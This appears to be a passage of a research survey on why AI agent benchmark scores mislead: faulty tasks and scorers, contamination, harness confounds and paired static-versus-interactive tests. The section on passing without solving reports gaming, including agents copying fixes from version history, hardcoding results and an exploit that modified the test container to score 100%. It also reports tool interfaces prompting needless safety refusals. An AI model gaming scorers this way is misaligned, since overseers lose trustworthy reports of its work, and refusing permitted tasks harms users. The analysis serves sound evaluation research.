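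The corrections also resolve the same ambiguity in opposite ways. The policy doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade a basic-economy ticket in order to change the flight. In τ³-bench, one task requires the agent to allow this and another requires it to refuse, with the customer's instructions adjusted to match. Both tasks can therefore be graded, but a new task based on the same policy would have the same ambiguity.

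### Correct work that fails

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task whose scorer expects the wrong sum. A customer wants to cancel two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The scorer required the text "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

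Shi and colleagues found many such faults when they looked for the hardest sound tasks in Harbor's collection. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. A language model then screened these for quality, which left 307 for human reviewers. Across more than 30 benchmarks, the reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken:

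- In one SWE-bench Pro task, the tests required certain identifiers and log messages that the instructions never mentioned.
- In CRustBench, where agents translate programs from C to Rust, the scorer insisted on one hand-written interface. It rejected correct programs whose functions had different signatures.
- In all four Gaia2 tasks that reached the reviewers, scheduled events such as incoming messages never fired, so every attempt ran out of time. This was a fault in Harbor's adaptation, not in Gaia2 itself.

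The share of broken tasks in the whole collection is probably much lower, because selecting tasks that strong models fail also selects tasks that nobody can pass. The same selection happens on any benchmark as models improve, because they solve the sound tasks first and a growing share of the remaining failures comes from flaws in the benchmark.

Obstacles in the environment are common too. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause those failures, because agents can recover from them. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the benchmark required a blank answer if the agent found nothing, while the harness required an answer along with a separate marker. Some models wrote an explanation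 instead of leaving the answer blank, which lowered their scores.

Maintainers can repair much of this. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues report that in 57% of these, the tests did not match the instructions. One task, for example, failed agents that changed even one byte of a database file, although the instructions didn't forbid it. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as the version of a software package, and 29% had resource limits that were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1%, the largest gain, without any change to the model or the harness.

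SWE-bench Verified still had faulty problems after one round of repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original developers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

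About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later, so it must have passed more than 50 of them. The engineers may have overestimated how hard some were to pass, and a strong model might guess the names that developers conventionally use. A model could also pass because it had already seen the solution.

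### Passing without solving the task

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its tasks or solutions were in the model's training data. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

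To look for contamination in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

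OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's higher estimate is compatible with that range because it also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

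The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3%. By OpenAI's counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Some of these have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes, but the engineers named that as the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks, which is too few to fully explain the gap between the top score and the share of sound tasks. Models must also have passed some tasks with unstated or misleading requirements, whether by guessing, remembering the solution or finding it during the attempt.

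Agents sometimes find existing solutions while attempting a task. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched the project's version history or the web for the later fix. CAIS responded by hiding the history and blocking GitHub, where the code is hosted. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

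Kapoor and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their logs. In eight AssistantBench attempts, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. Eight cases are too few to change a leaderboard much, but nobody would have noticed them from the scores alone. On two science benchmarks, some agents passed the tests by writing plausible results directly into their programs without doing the computation. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that a harness supplied with τ-bench included some of the benchmark's own tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded all their results from that harness.

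Writing expected results into a program is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high grade by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. The most extreme case, described in the review of earlier audits in *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), is an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the official scorers ran their tests inside a container that the agent could modify, and accepted whatever results the tests produced.

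Finding a leaked answer or a loophole in a scorer can take quite good reasoning, but not the reasoning about software or science that people assume the score measures.

### ComtradeBench, where a script nearly ties with the best models

In the cases so far, the main problem was usually either the task or the scorer. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, and found that the harness and the scorer were both at fault and that each hid the other's effects.

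The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service that is deliberately unreliable. It must fetch every page, retry after temporary errors, remove duplicates and drop rows that contain only totals. It then submits the cleaned records, a short description of them and a log of its work. A random seed determines all the data, so the researchers know which records are correct.

Kimi and Claude tied at 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, two open models of very different sizes, got identical scores on every seed of one task.

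The harness was one cause. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The unreliable service is meant to make these steps difficult, but the harness handled them and left the model to fill in a few blanks, such as which query to run.

The scorer was the other cause, because it graded the form of the submission and never compared the records with the true ones. For "correctness", it checked whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had declared. For "robustness", it checked whether the log mentioned a retry. When the researchers submitted 2,345 invented records, they got 0.987 out of 1, the same score as for the correct records. An empty file with a tidy description and log got 0.648.

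To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues defined three levels of help from the harness:

- At L0, the original set-up, the harness carries out all the difficult steps.
- At L1, the harness goes through the pages and writes the final file. The model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At L2, the model makes all the decisions and also has to write out the cleaned records itself.

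They also wrote a new scorer that compares the submission with the true records. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of submitted rows that are correct) and recall (the share of true records that the agent submitted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that submits 70% of the records and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so its F1 is 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. An agent that submits only invented records has an F1 of zero.

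The researchers then ran seven models on the task with duplicate records, at L0 and at L2, and graded every attempt with both scorers. The table shows averages over five seeds. The models share one row for L0 because their L0 scores were identical.

| Model | Level | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | L0 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | L2 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | L2 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
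| Claude Haiku 4.5 | L2 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | L2 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | L2 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | L2 | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | L2 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the scorer leaves all seven models tied. Their L0 submissions are byte-for-byte identical because the harness produced them, and the new scorer correctly gives them all full marks. Replacing only the harness produces differences between the models, but the old scorer measures them incorrectly. It puts Sonnet 18 points above GPT-5 although both submitted perfect records, and it gives Llama more than half marks for submissions with nothing correct. With both changes, the scores reflect what each model submitted.

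The old scorer also affected one of the researchers' own experiments. They had preregistered a prediction that steadily worsening faults would do more harm than constant faults of the same average severity. GPT-5's results under the old scorer confirmed this by a small but statistically significant margin. The same attempts showed no difference under the new scorer, because GPT-5's records were equally correct in both conditions.

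A larger test at L2 covered eight models and five tasks, with ten seeds per task. Average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 (0.930) and the smaller Haiku 4.5 (0.924) had almost the same average, but GPT-5 scored zero on its worst run and Haiku never fell below 0.787.

### Which decisions the model makes

From this case, Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that a benchmark has to meet before its score supports a claim about a model:

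D_claimed ⊆ D_model

If a benchmark is presented as a test of certain decisions, its harness must leave all of those decisions to the model. ComtradeBench was presented as a test of how well models handle an unreliable service, but at L0 the harness handled the unreliability for them. Designers can fix this by returning those decisions to the model or by presenting the score as a result for the whole system, including the harness.

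The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the scorer also has to be sound and the decision has to make a difference. At L1, the models could choose between retrying and skipping, but they always retried in all 120 attempts, so their scores did not show how well they make that choice.

A task can meet the condition and still measure something other than what its name suggests. GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 attempts. In the logs, it always began by requesting page 0, although the service counts from page 1. The service rejected the request with a message that suggested trying again, as it does for temporary faults. In 14 attempts, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it kept repeating the same request and finally submitted an empty file. Its score therefore measured how often it recovered from a misleading error message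 rather than how well it could remove duplicates.

The zeros for Llama and Qwen are also poor evidence of how well they make decisions. At L1, where the harness writes the file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, as the other models did. At L2, it had to retype all the records in one submission, and its submission was empty. With enough records, every model fails at this retyping. On a task with 750 records, the limit on output length would have kept even a perfect agent's F1 below 0.5, and Fable 5 scored 0.043. The researchers left that task out of the averages.

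ComtradeBench covers only one stylised kind of data collection, and the checks on other benchmarks were small. On τ-bench, the researchers replayed a successful attempt and then corrupted either one database entry or the final answer. The official scorer passed the original and failed both corrupted versions, but it passed an empty attempt on 5 of 115 retail tasks. On 400 items from BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard, the scorer accepted every correct call and rejected every corrupted one. Of the nine benchmarks whose scorers the researchers classified, only ComtradeBench graded form alone, so a scorer this bad seems rare.

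Scores did differ between harnesses on τ-bench. GPT-4o solved 67% of the tasks in one of the four harnesses supplied with the benchmark and 40% in another. But each test had only 15 tasks, and when the researchers repeated one test with Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged set-up, its score changed by 13 points. These results are too noisy to show how often harnesses take over the decisions that a benchmark is meant to measure. However often this happens, a score can't measure how well a model makes a decision if the harness makes it instead.

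## The same problem with and without the agent setting

Zhang and colleagues repaired ComtradeBench by changing how much of the work the model had to do, while the trade data stayed the same. A paired test goes further and removes the whole agent setting. It presents one problem in two versions. In the static version, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model only has to answer. In the interactive version, the model has to find the information, or carry out the solution, with tools. The result is a difference between two success rates:

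gap = static success rate − interactive success rate

For the flight from Lisbon to Berlin, the static prompt would contain the travel policy, a list of all the flights with their fares, stops and baggage fees, and the question of which one to book. A model that leaves out the baggage fee here has made a reasoning error, since no tools are involved. If a model correctly picks the evening flight from the list but books the other one as an agent, it can reach the right conclusion when it has the facts, so something about the agent setting must have caused the mistake.

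### What has to match

The gap means this only if the two versions differ in nothing else, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. At least five things have to match or be under control:

- **The problems.** Both versions need the same individual problems, because two sets of the same general kind can differ in difficulty.
- **The information.** The static prompt should contain what the agent could have found, without doing the agent's thinking for it. A prompt that lists only the two flights worth comparing also removes the job of ignoring the others.
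- **The scoring.** If the static version asks for a yes or no and the interactive version requires a complete booking, a guess helps only in the static version.
- **The limits.** The model needs the same reasoning setting and enough room to write in both versions. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, goes a step further and varies the number of messages its agents may use.
- **Memory.** The model must not know the answer already.

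A third, closed-book version gives the model neither documents nor tools, so it can check for memory. *MagTrace* (2026) does this for questions about the magnetic order of materials, which agents have to answer from the scientific literature. It tests four Claude models closed-book, with a single search, and as full agents. Every model did best as a full agent. Two of the models remembered some of the answers, so their closed-book average was slightly higher than their average after one search, though the difference was within the margin of error. Without the closed-book version, the remembered answers would have looked like successful research.

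### School arithmetic behind a search tool

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and asks how many she sold altogether. In the interactive version, the agent sees only the question, and the two facts are in separate documents, such as a chat in which Natalia tells her father about April and a diary entry about May.

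The full database has 32,315 such documents from 7,323 problems, or about four per problem. A search returns the five documents closest in meaning to the query, and the agent can page through up to 100. Searching for "Natalia" doesn't always work, because the researchers removed the names from the text of about 30% of the documents. When several problems share a name, the question includes a date to distinguish them.

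The table shows results for eight models on a sample of 100 problems. Revisits are tool calls in which the agent returned to a topic it had already searched and left.

| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem | Problems with all documents found | Revisits, share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% | 16% |
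| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% | 4% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 loses about 33 percentage points in the agent setting and DeepSeek-V3 about 80. These figures treat the static success rate as 100%, because the researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve with the right documents in the prompt. This filter makes a static rate near 100% plausible for GPT-5, but is weaker evidence of one for Llama-4-Scout, which might fail some problems that Claude solved.

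The filter also doesn't guarantee that an agent can solve the interactive version. Twelve of the 100 problems were not solved by any model. On the other 88, o3's success rate is 78%, so if the 12 are all impossible to solve by searching, its gap shrinks from 32 points to 22.

Both versions require the same arithmetic, so arithmetic probably explains little of the gap. The strongest models searched far more than the others, which suggests that the weaker ones stopped too early. To test this, the researchers told three open models to keep searching whenever they tried to stop.

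| Model | Tool calls per problem | All documents found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 5.4 → 24.8 | 24% → 44% | 37% → 40% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.1 → 6.2 | 17% → 32% | 20% → 13% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.1 → 21.5 | 9% → 20% | 13% → 26% |

All three found complete evidence about twice as often, but only Scout's accuracy clearly improved. Maverick had all the documents it needed for 32% of the problems but answered only 13% correctly, so it failed on at least 19% despite having complete evidence. Forced searching fills the context with irrelevant documents, which may be why the extra evidence helped so little.

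Zhu and colleagues propose that the quality of the searches matters more than their number. They grouped the documents into 250 topics and assigned each search to the nearest one. Models that often revisited earlier topics were more accurate. One problem was to find how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. o3's third search, for a payment "ledger", fell under the topic of financial records and found nothing useful. Two searches later, o3 returned to that topic with simpler words and found Becky's discount record.

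The correlation is strong, but part of it follows from how revisits are defined. A revisit takes at least three calls (searching a topic, leaving it and coming back), so models that average two calls can make hardly any. When the researchers forced Kimi K2 and Scout to keep searching, revisits rose to 32% and 35% of their calls, a larger share than o3's, but both models remained far less accurate.

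An experiment with extra tools is also inconclusive. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B a second search tool and told it to use the tool to return to earlier queries, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 46%. But a tool for exploring new queries raised it to 42%. Both tools work exactly like the ordinary search, and with either one the model made about four calls per problem instead of one. This model's gains may have come more from the extra searching than from revisiting earlier queries.

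### Correct answers without the evidence

o3 found all the documents for 53% of the problems but answered 68% correctly. Even if it made no mistakes when it had complete evidence, at least 15 points of its score came from problems where something was missing. It must have answered about a third of those problems correctly.

This could happen in several ways. The researchers had a language model turn unstated assumptions into separate facts, so some documents may contain things that o3 would have assumed anyway. o3 may also have guessed the missing number from the others. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model that remembers the problem about Natalia's clips can answer 72 without opening a document. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one search per problem, found complete evidence for 8% of problems and got 19% right, which also suggests guessing or memory. A closed-book version would show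 how much memory contributes.

Models sometimes succeed in the interactive version without completing the search, and sometimes fail after completing it. The interactive success rate therefore doesn't cleanly measure whether a model can find the evidence and then use it, and the gap between the versions is the net effect of both cases.

Scores also depend on the search engine. When the researchers replaced the default engine's text-matching model with a small open one, o3 fell from 68% to 56%, Grok-4 from 53% to 41% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 38% to 23%. Kimi K2 stayed at about 38%, so it went from level with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 points ahead. These figures don't support the researchers' claims that the effect was marginal and that the order of the models stayed the same. Scores also depend on the amount of irrelevant material. With a sixteenth of the problems and documents, o3 scored 80% and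 Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 25% to 54%, although the arithmetic was no easier.

The harness affected some models far more than others. Claude Opus scored 4% because it often asked the user for the missing facts, which is a sensible response. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero because it expected a different format for tool calls. The main comparison excludes both models. A longer prompt with examples lowered GPT-5's score from 67% to 57%.

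The limit of 4,096 output tokens probably cut off few answers, since o3 and GPT-5 averaged only about 400 to 600 tokens per round, though a few responses may have been much longer. The small sample is a bigger problem. With 100 problems, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and repeating the same problems with three random seeds doesn't remove the error that comes from which problems were chosen. o3's lead over GPT-5 is therefore too small to show which model is better. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

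### Judging an action and carrying it out

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of task, using SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and smart-home control. In a typical case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent has to establish that this charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count as evidence.

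The benchmark has five parts. In the static part, the model receives a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it or defer. In the other four, the agent uses tools to investigate, and the correct response is then, depending on the part, to do nothing, take one action, take a chain of actions, or take actions whose dependencies branch and join. A program checks each attempt and fails it if the agent acted before looking up every required fact, even if the action was right. An agent that does nothing at all also fails because it hasn't investigated, which closes the loophole in τ-bench's refusal tasks.

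The table shows the success rates of five models, each in a harness associated with its own model family.

| Model | Static judgement | Investigate, then do nothing | One action | Chain | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
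| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

GLM-5.2 ties with Claude Opus 5 for first place on static judgement but is almost 50 points behind on chains of actions. Someone choosing a model by its judgement score alone would miss this gap.

Most failures began before the agent acted. When the task called for investigating and taking no action, agents stopped investigating too soon in 22% to 63% of attempts, depending on the model and harness. When the task required one action, 37% to 67% of the agents that acted did so before they had all the evidence. Agents that acted after collecting all the evidence succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, and 83% of the time in the tenth. Agents therefore rarely failed because they wrote the wrong tool call. In chains and branching tasks, agents also failed by carrying out only some of the required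 actions.

The static and interactive parts of the table use different cases, so they are not a paired test. Lin and colleagues therefore turned 100 of the single-action cases into static ones, with all the evidence and the correct action in the prompt, and ran two models on them. One of the harnesses, which they used with every model, was a plain agent loop built with the evaluation framework Inspect. The gaps were very large, as the first three columns of figures show.

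| Model and harness | Static | Interactive | Gap | Gap in the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect | 95 | 52 | 43 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.2 in Inspect | 97 | 28 | 69 | −10.1 |
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode | 99 | 33 | 66 | 13.1 |

In all 100 static cases the right answer was "allow", so a model that allowed everything would have scored 100%. To check whether the systems were doing this, the researchers tested them on 24 invalid actions, and all three systems rejected every one. They also built a balanced test from 33 tasks, each in three variants: one with a valid action, one with a wrong detail and one with a decisive record missing. A model that always answered "allow" would score 33% on this test. In both the static and interactive versions, the model is given a proposed action to judge, but in the interactive version it also has to look up the evidence.

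The gaps in the balanced test, in the last column, are far smaller. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each lost only about 5 points. The balanced test uses different cases, but the gaps are probably smaller mainly because of the scoring. The balanced test grades only the decision, whereas the original interactive version also fails an agent that takes the right action on incomplete evidence. The static version supplies all the evidence in the prompt, so the model can't make this mistake. Much of the 43-to-69-point gap therefore seems to reflect whether agents check everything before they act, which matters when they issue refunds but is separate from whether they can recognise a valid one.

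Invalid outputs account for part of the remaining gaps. Claude Opus 5 in Inspect had the largest gap, 22 points, but 24 of its 99 interactive answers were invalid, compared with 5 of its static ones. Among its valid answers, all 94 static ones and 72 of the 75 interactive ones were correct, a gap of 4 points.

GLM-5.2 in Inspect scored 10 points higher in the interactive version, for the opposite reason. It gave 23 invalid answers in the static version and one in the interactive version. Among valid answers, the static version was again ahead, with 96% correct against 85%. Dropping invalid answers can also bias a comparison, because models may produce them on the harder cases. Still, which version scores higher shouldn't depend, as it did here, on whether a model closed its answer in the required way.

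These results leave out two of the ten systems, the Qwen configurations. Infrastructure failures left each with only one complete set of variants, so Lin and colleagues rightly gave no estimate for them.

The average gap can also be small when many individual results change. On the 570 interactive cases, Qwen3.8-Flash scored only 2.8 points higher in the Qwen Code harness than in the Inspect harness, but 75 cases succeeded only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect. The agent setting may likewise help on some problems and hurt on others, even if the average gap is near zero.

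### Adding code to a scientific task

Besides searching, an agent may have to write and run code. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines this requirement. Its benchmark, DISSECT, has nine life-science tasks, including two matched pairs. The two tasks in a pair have identical scientific content, but only one requires the model to run code.

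Some models scored near the maximum without code and near zero with it. The ranking of the models could also change, including which one came first. If a benchmark contained only the version with code, readers might conclude that the failing models lacked scientific knowledge, when the obstacle was running the code. Code tools sometimes lowered scores on tasks that relied heavily on reasoning.

The paper also found that the mere presence of a tool interface could make a model refuse a task for safety reasons. The refusals disappeared when the researchers removed the tools. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make this look like a loss of ability. This is especially misleading in a paired test, because the refusals occur mostly in the setting with tools and widen the gap between the two scores. Reporting refusals separately would solve the problem and also show how safety training affects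 the model in each setting.

The paper rightly calls its evidence preliminary, since it has only two pairs. They show that such collapses and reversals can occur, but they are little evidence of how common these are in other scientific benchmarks.

An agent can also fail at using a tool because of the tool itself. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a test in which several research agents had to retrieve records from a public scientific database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy later rose to nearly 100%. Luebbert concludes that the databases should become easier for agents to use.

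### When the interactive version is easier

The agent setting doesn't always make a problem harder. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) has models solve logic puzzles either by giving the whole solution at once or by making one move at a time, in which case they can check the board for broken rules and correct themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles directly and 33.3% interactively, a difference of four puzzles. A model that does no reasoning before it answers gained 30 points.

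Here the tools add information, because the board shows when the model has broken a rule and the static prompt doesn't. The gap therefore measures how much a model benefits from feedback, and a negative gap doesn't show that acting through tools is easy. The benchmark's paper treats depth of reasoning and agentic iteration as separate abilities. But the models that reasoned least gained the most, which suggests that checking the board partly replaces reasoning in advance.

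Changing the search engine along with the agent setting can reverse the ranking of two models. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests systems on questions about a collection of documents. Some systems search the files once and then answer, while others work as agents that can search repeatedly with BM25, a keyword-matching method. GPT-5 scored 50% with a single file search and 78% as an agent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 72% to 59%. GPT-5 therefore went from 22 points behind Gemini to 19 points ahead.

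GPT-5 may be much better at searching step by step, but the single-search systems didn't use BM25, so it may just have had a worse search engine in the first comparison. People using the same BM25 tool as the agents scored 82%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro, which shows that most of the questions can be answered with that tool. The GSM-Agent results don't show whether the 12 problems that no model solved can be answered with the tools provided.

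### Removing the user or supplying the plan

A benchmark designer can also leave most of the agent setting in place and remove one part of it. Barres and colleagues did this with the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They compared three versions:

- In the default version, the agent works out the problem and talks the simulated customer through repairing the phone.
- In the no-user version, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls the phone itself.
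- In the version with a supplied plan, the customer is back, but the agent receives the full sequence of tool calls that solves the task, including the customer's.

Adding the customer back to the no-user version lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. The two models solved about 34% and 42% of the tasks in the default version, so they must have solved roughly 52% and 67% without the customer. Communication was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-4.1 still failed about half the tasks without it.

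Giving the models the plan also raised success, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. Like the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, this version removes the need to plan, so the models only have to execute. Even with the right steps, they sometimes failed to guide the customer through them. Adding a more detailed policy document with step-by-step workflows helped slightly in the other two versions but hurt in this one. Barres and colleagues suspect that two sets of instructions confused the models.

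The paper describes the no-user version as isolating the agent's reasoning, which is a slight overstatement. The agent still has to call tools correctly, and it has more tools to handle because it takes over the customer's. The summary also tells the agent what counts as success, which it would otherwise have to find out. Removing the customer also removes the customer's occasional mistakes, which may account for a few of the 18 to 25 points.

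The gap in success rate between the no-user and default versions narrowed from 30–40 points to less than 20 on tasks that required more actions. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that long tasks are hard even without a customer. Long tasks are hard without one, but the narrower gap doesn't mean that customers matter less in them. The default success rate was close to zero beyond seven actions, so the gap there couldn't be larger than the no-user success rate and had to shrink as that rate fell.

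These models were from early 2025. The telecom tasks are now saturated, so removing the customer could hardly raise the best scores. The method is still useful, but it needs harder tasks.

### Giving up early or concluding wrongly

Suppose a model does well on the static version but stops searching too early on the interactive one. Whether this is a reasoning failure depends on why it stopped. The model reasoned badly if it wrongly concluded that it had every fact it needed. But it may have correctly inferred that a fact was missing and answered anyway, because it lacked persistence or had learned in training to answer quickly. The gap between the static and interactive scores is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning failed.

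The record of an agent's attempt can help show where it failed. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark on finding papers that could inspire new research, traces where agents lose the papers they should have found. About half never appeared in any of an agent's search results. Of those that did, about two-thirds came from the first search, which used the question as written. Later searches added few, so more searching of the same kind would have helped little. In one case, though, agents misjudged papers that the search had found. The search engine ranked two of the right papers first and fifth, but one agent kept only one of them in its final list and another kept neither.

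An experiment can show more than the record of a run, because it can remove the search and leave the evidence incomplete. Lin and colleagues chose 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. Three systems still acted in 47% to 53% of the attempts. In 65 of the 66 attempts in which the systems acted, they had used the tool that should have returned the missing record, so they had usually looked in roughly the right place.

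The researchers then gave the agents the relevant tool results, with the record still missing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash now acted in 18 of the 43 cases instead of 23, GLM-5.2 in 14 instead of 20, and Qwen3.8-Flash in 13 instead of 23. Only Qwen's improvement was clearly larger than chance would explain. Even with no searching to do, the agents acted without the necessary evidence in 30% to 42% of cases, so poor searching can't explain these failures.

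Surprisingly, the agents were more careful when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. Perhaps the assurance drew their attention to the record's absence. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

The same systems could recognise missing evidence when asked whether to allow, block or defer. A third of the cases in the balanced test had a decisive record missing, and the right answer was to defer. In the static version, GLM-5.2 in ZCode made only five mistakes in all 99 cases, so it deferred correctly in at least 28 of these 33. Yet when it had the tool results and a task to complete, it acted without the record in a third of the cases. The two experiments don't use identical cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the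 question itself hints that something may be wrong and that deferring is an option. A static version can be easier than an interactive one with exactly the same facts, because the model is given a question that the agent would have to think of itself.

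## Generated environments that control knowledge and difficulty

Researchers can also isolate a skill by building an artificial world for the agent, whereas a paired test removes the agent setting. If they invent all the facts, a model can't answer from memory, as it might with GSM-Agent's published arithmetic problems. If a program generates the tasks, researchers can change one parameter at a time, as LOCA-bench does with the amount of text, and trace a fall in the score to that parameter. With ComtradeBench's seeded generator, they also know every correct answer.

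For the flight from Lisbon to Berlin, a generator could replace both cities with invented ones, so that no model already knows their airport codes. It could then add more and more flights that look cheapest only if the agent ignores the cost of a bag.

### Invented facts

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) contains two versions of a small encyclopedia with more than 6,000 linked pages. Both describe the same network of 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. One version uses the real names. In the other, a program renamed the people, places and organisations and changed the dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The new name still identifies a university, so a model can use general knowledge but not remembered facts about Toronto.

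The models answered questions that combine facts from several pages, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. They also acted as agents that had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results. The question scores measure how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer, and the navigation scores are success rates.

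| Task | What the model gets | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Only the question | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions | Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions | Results of repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Questions | Ten pages, including all the relevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Navigation | Links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation | Links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

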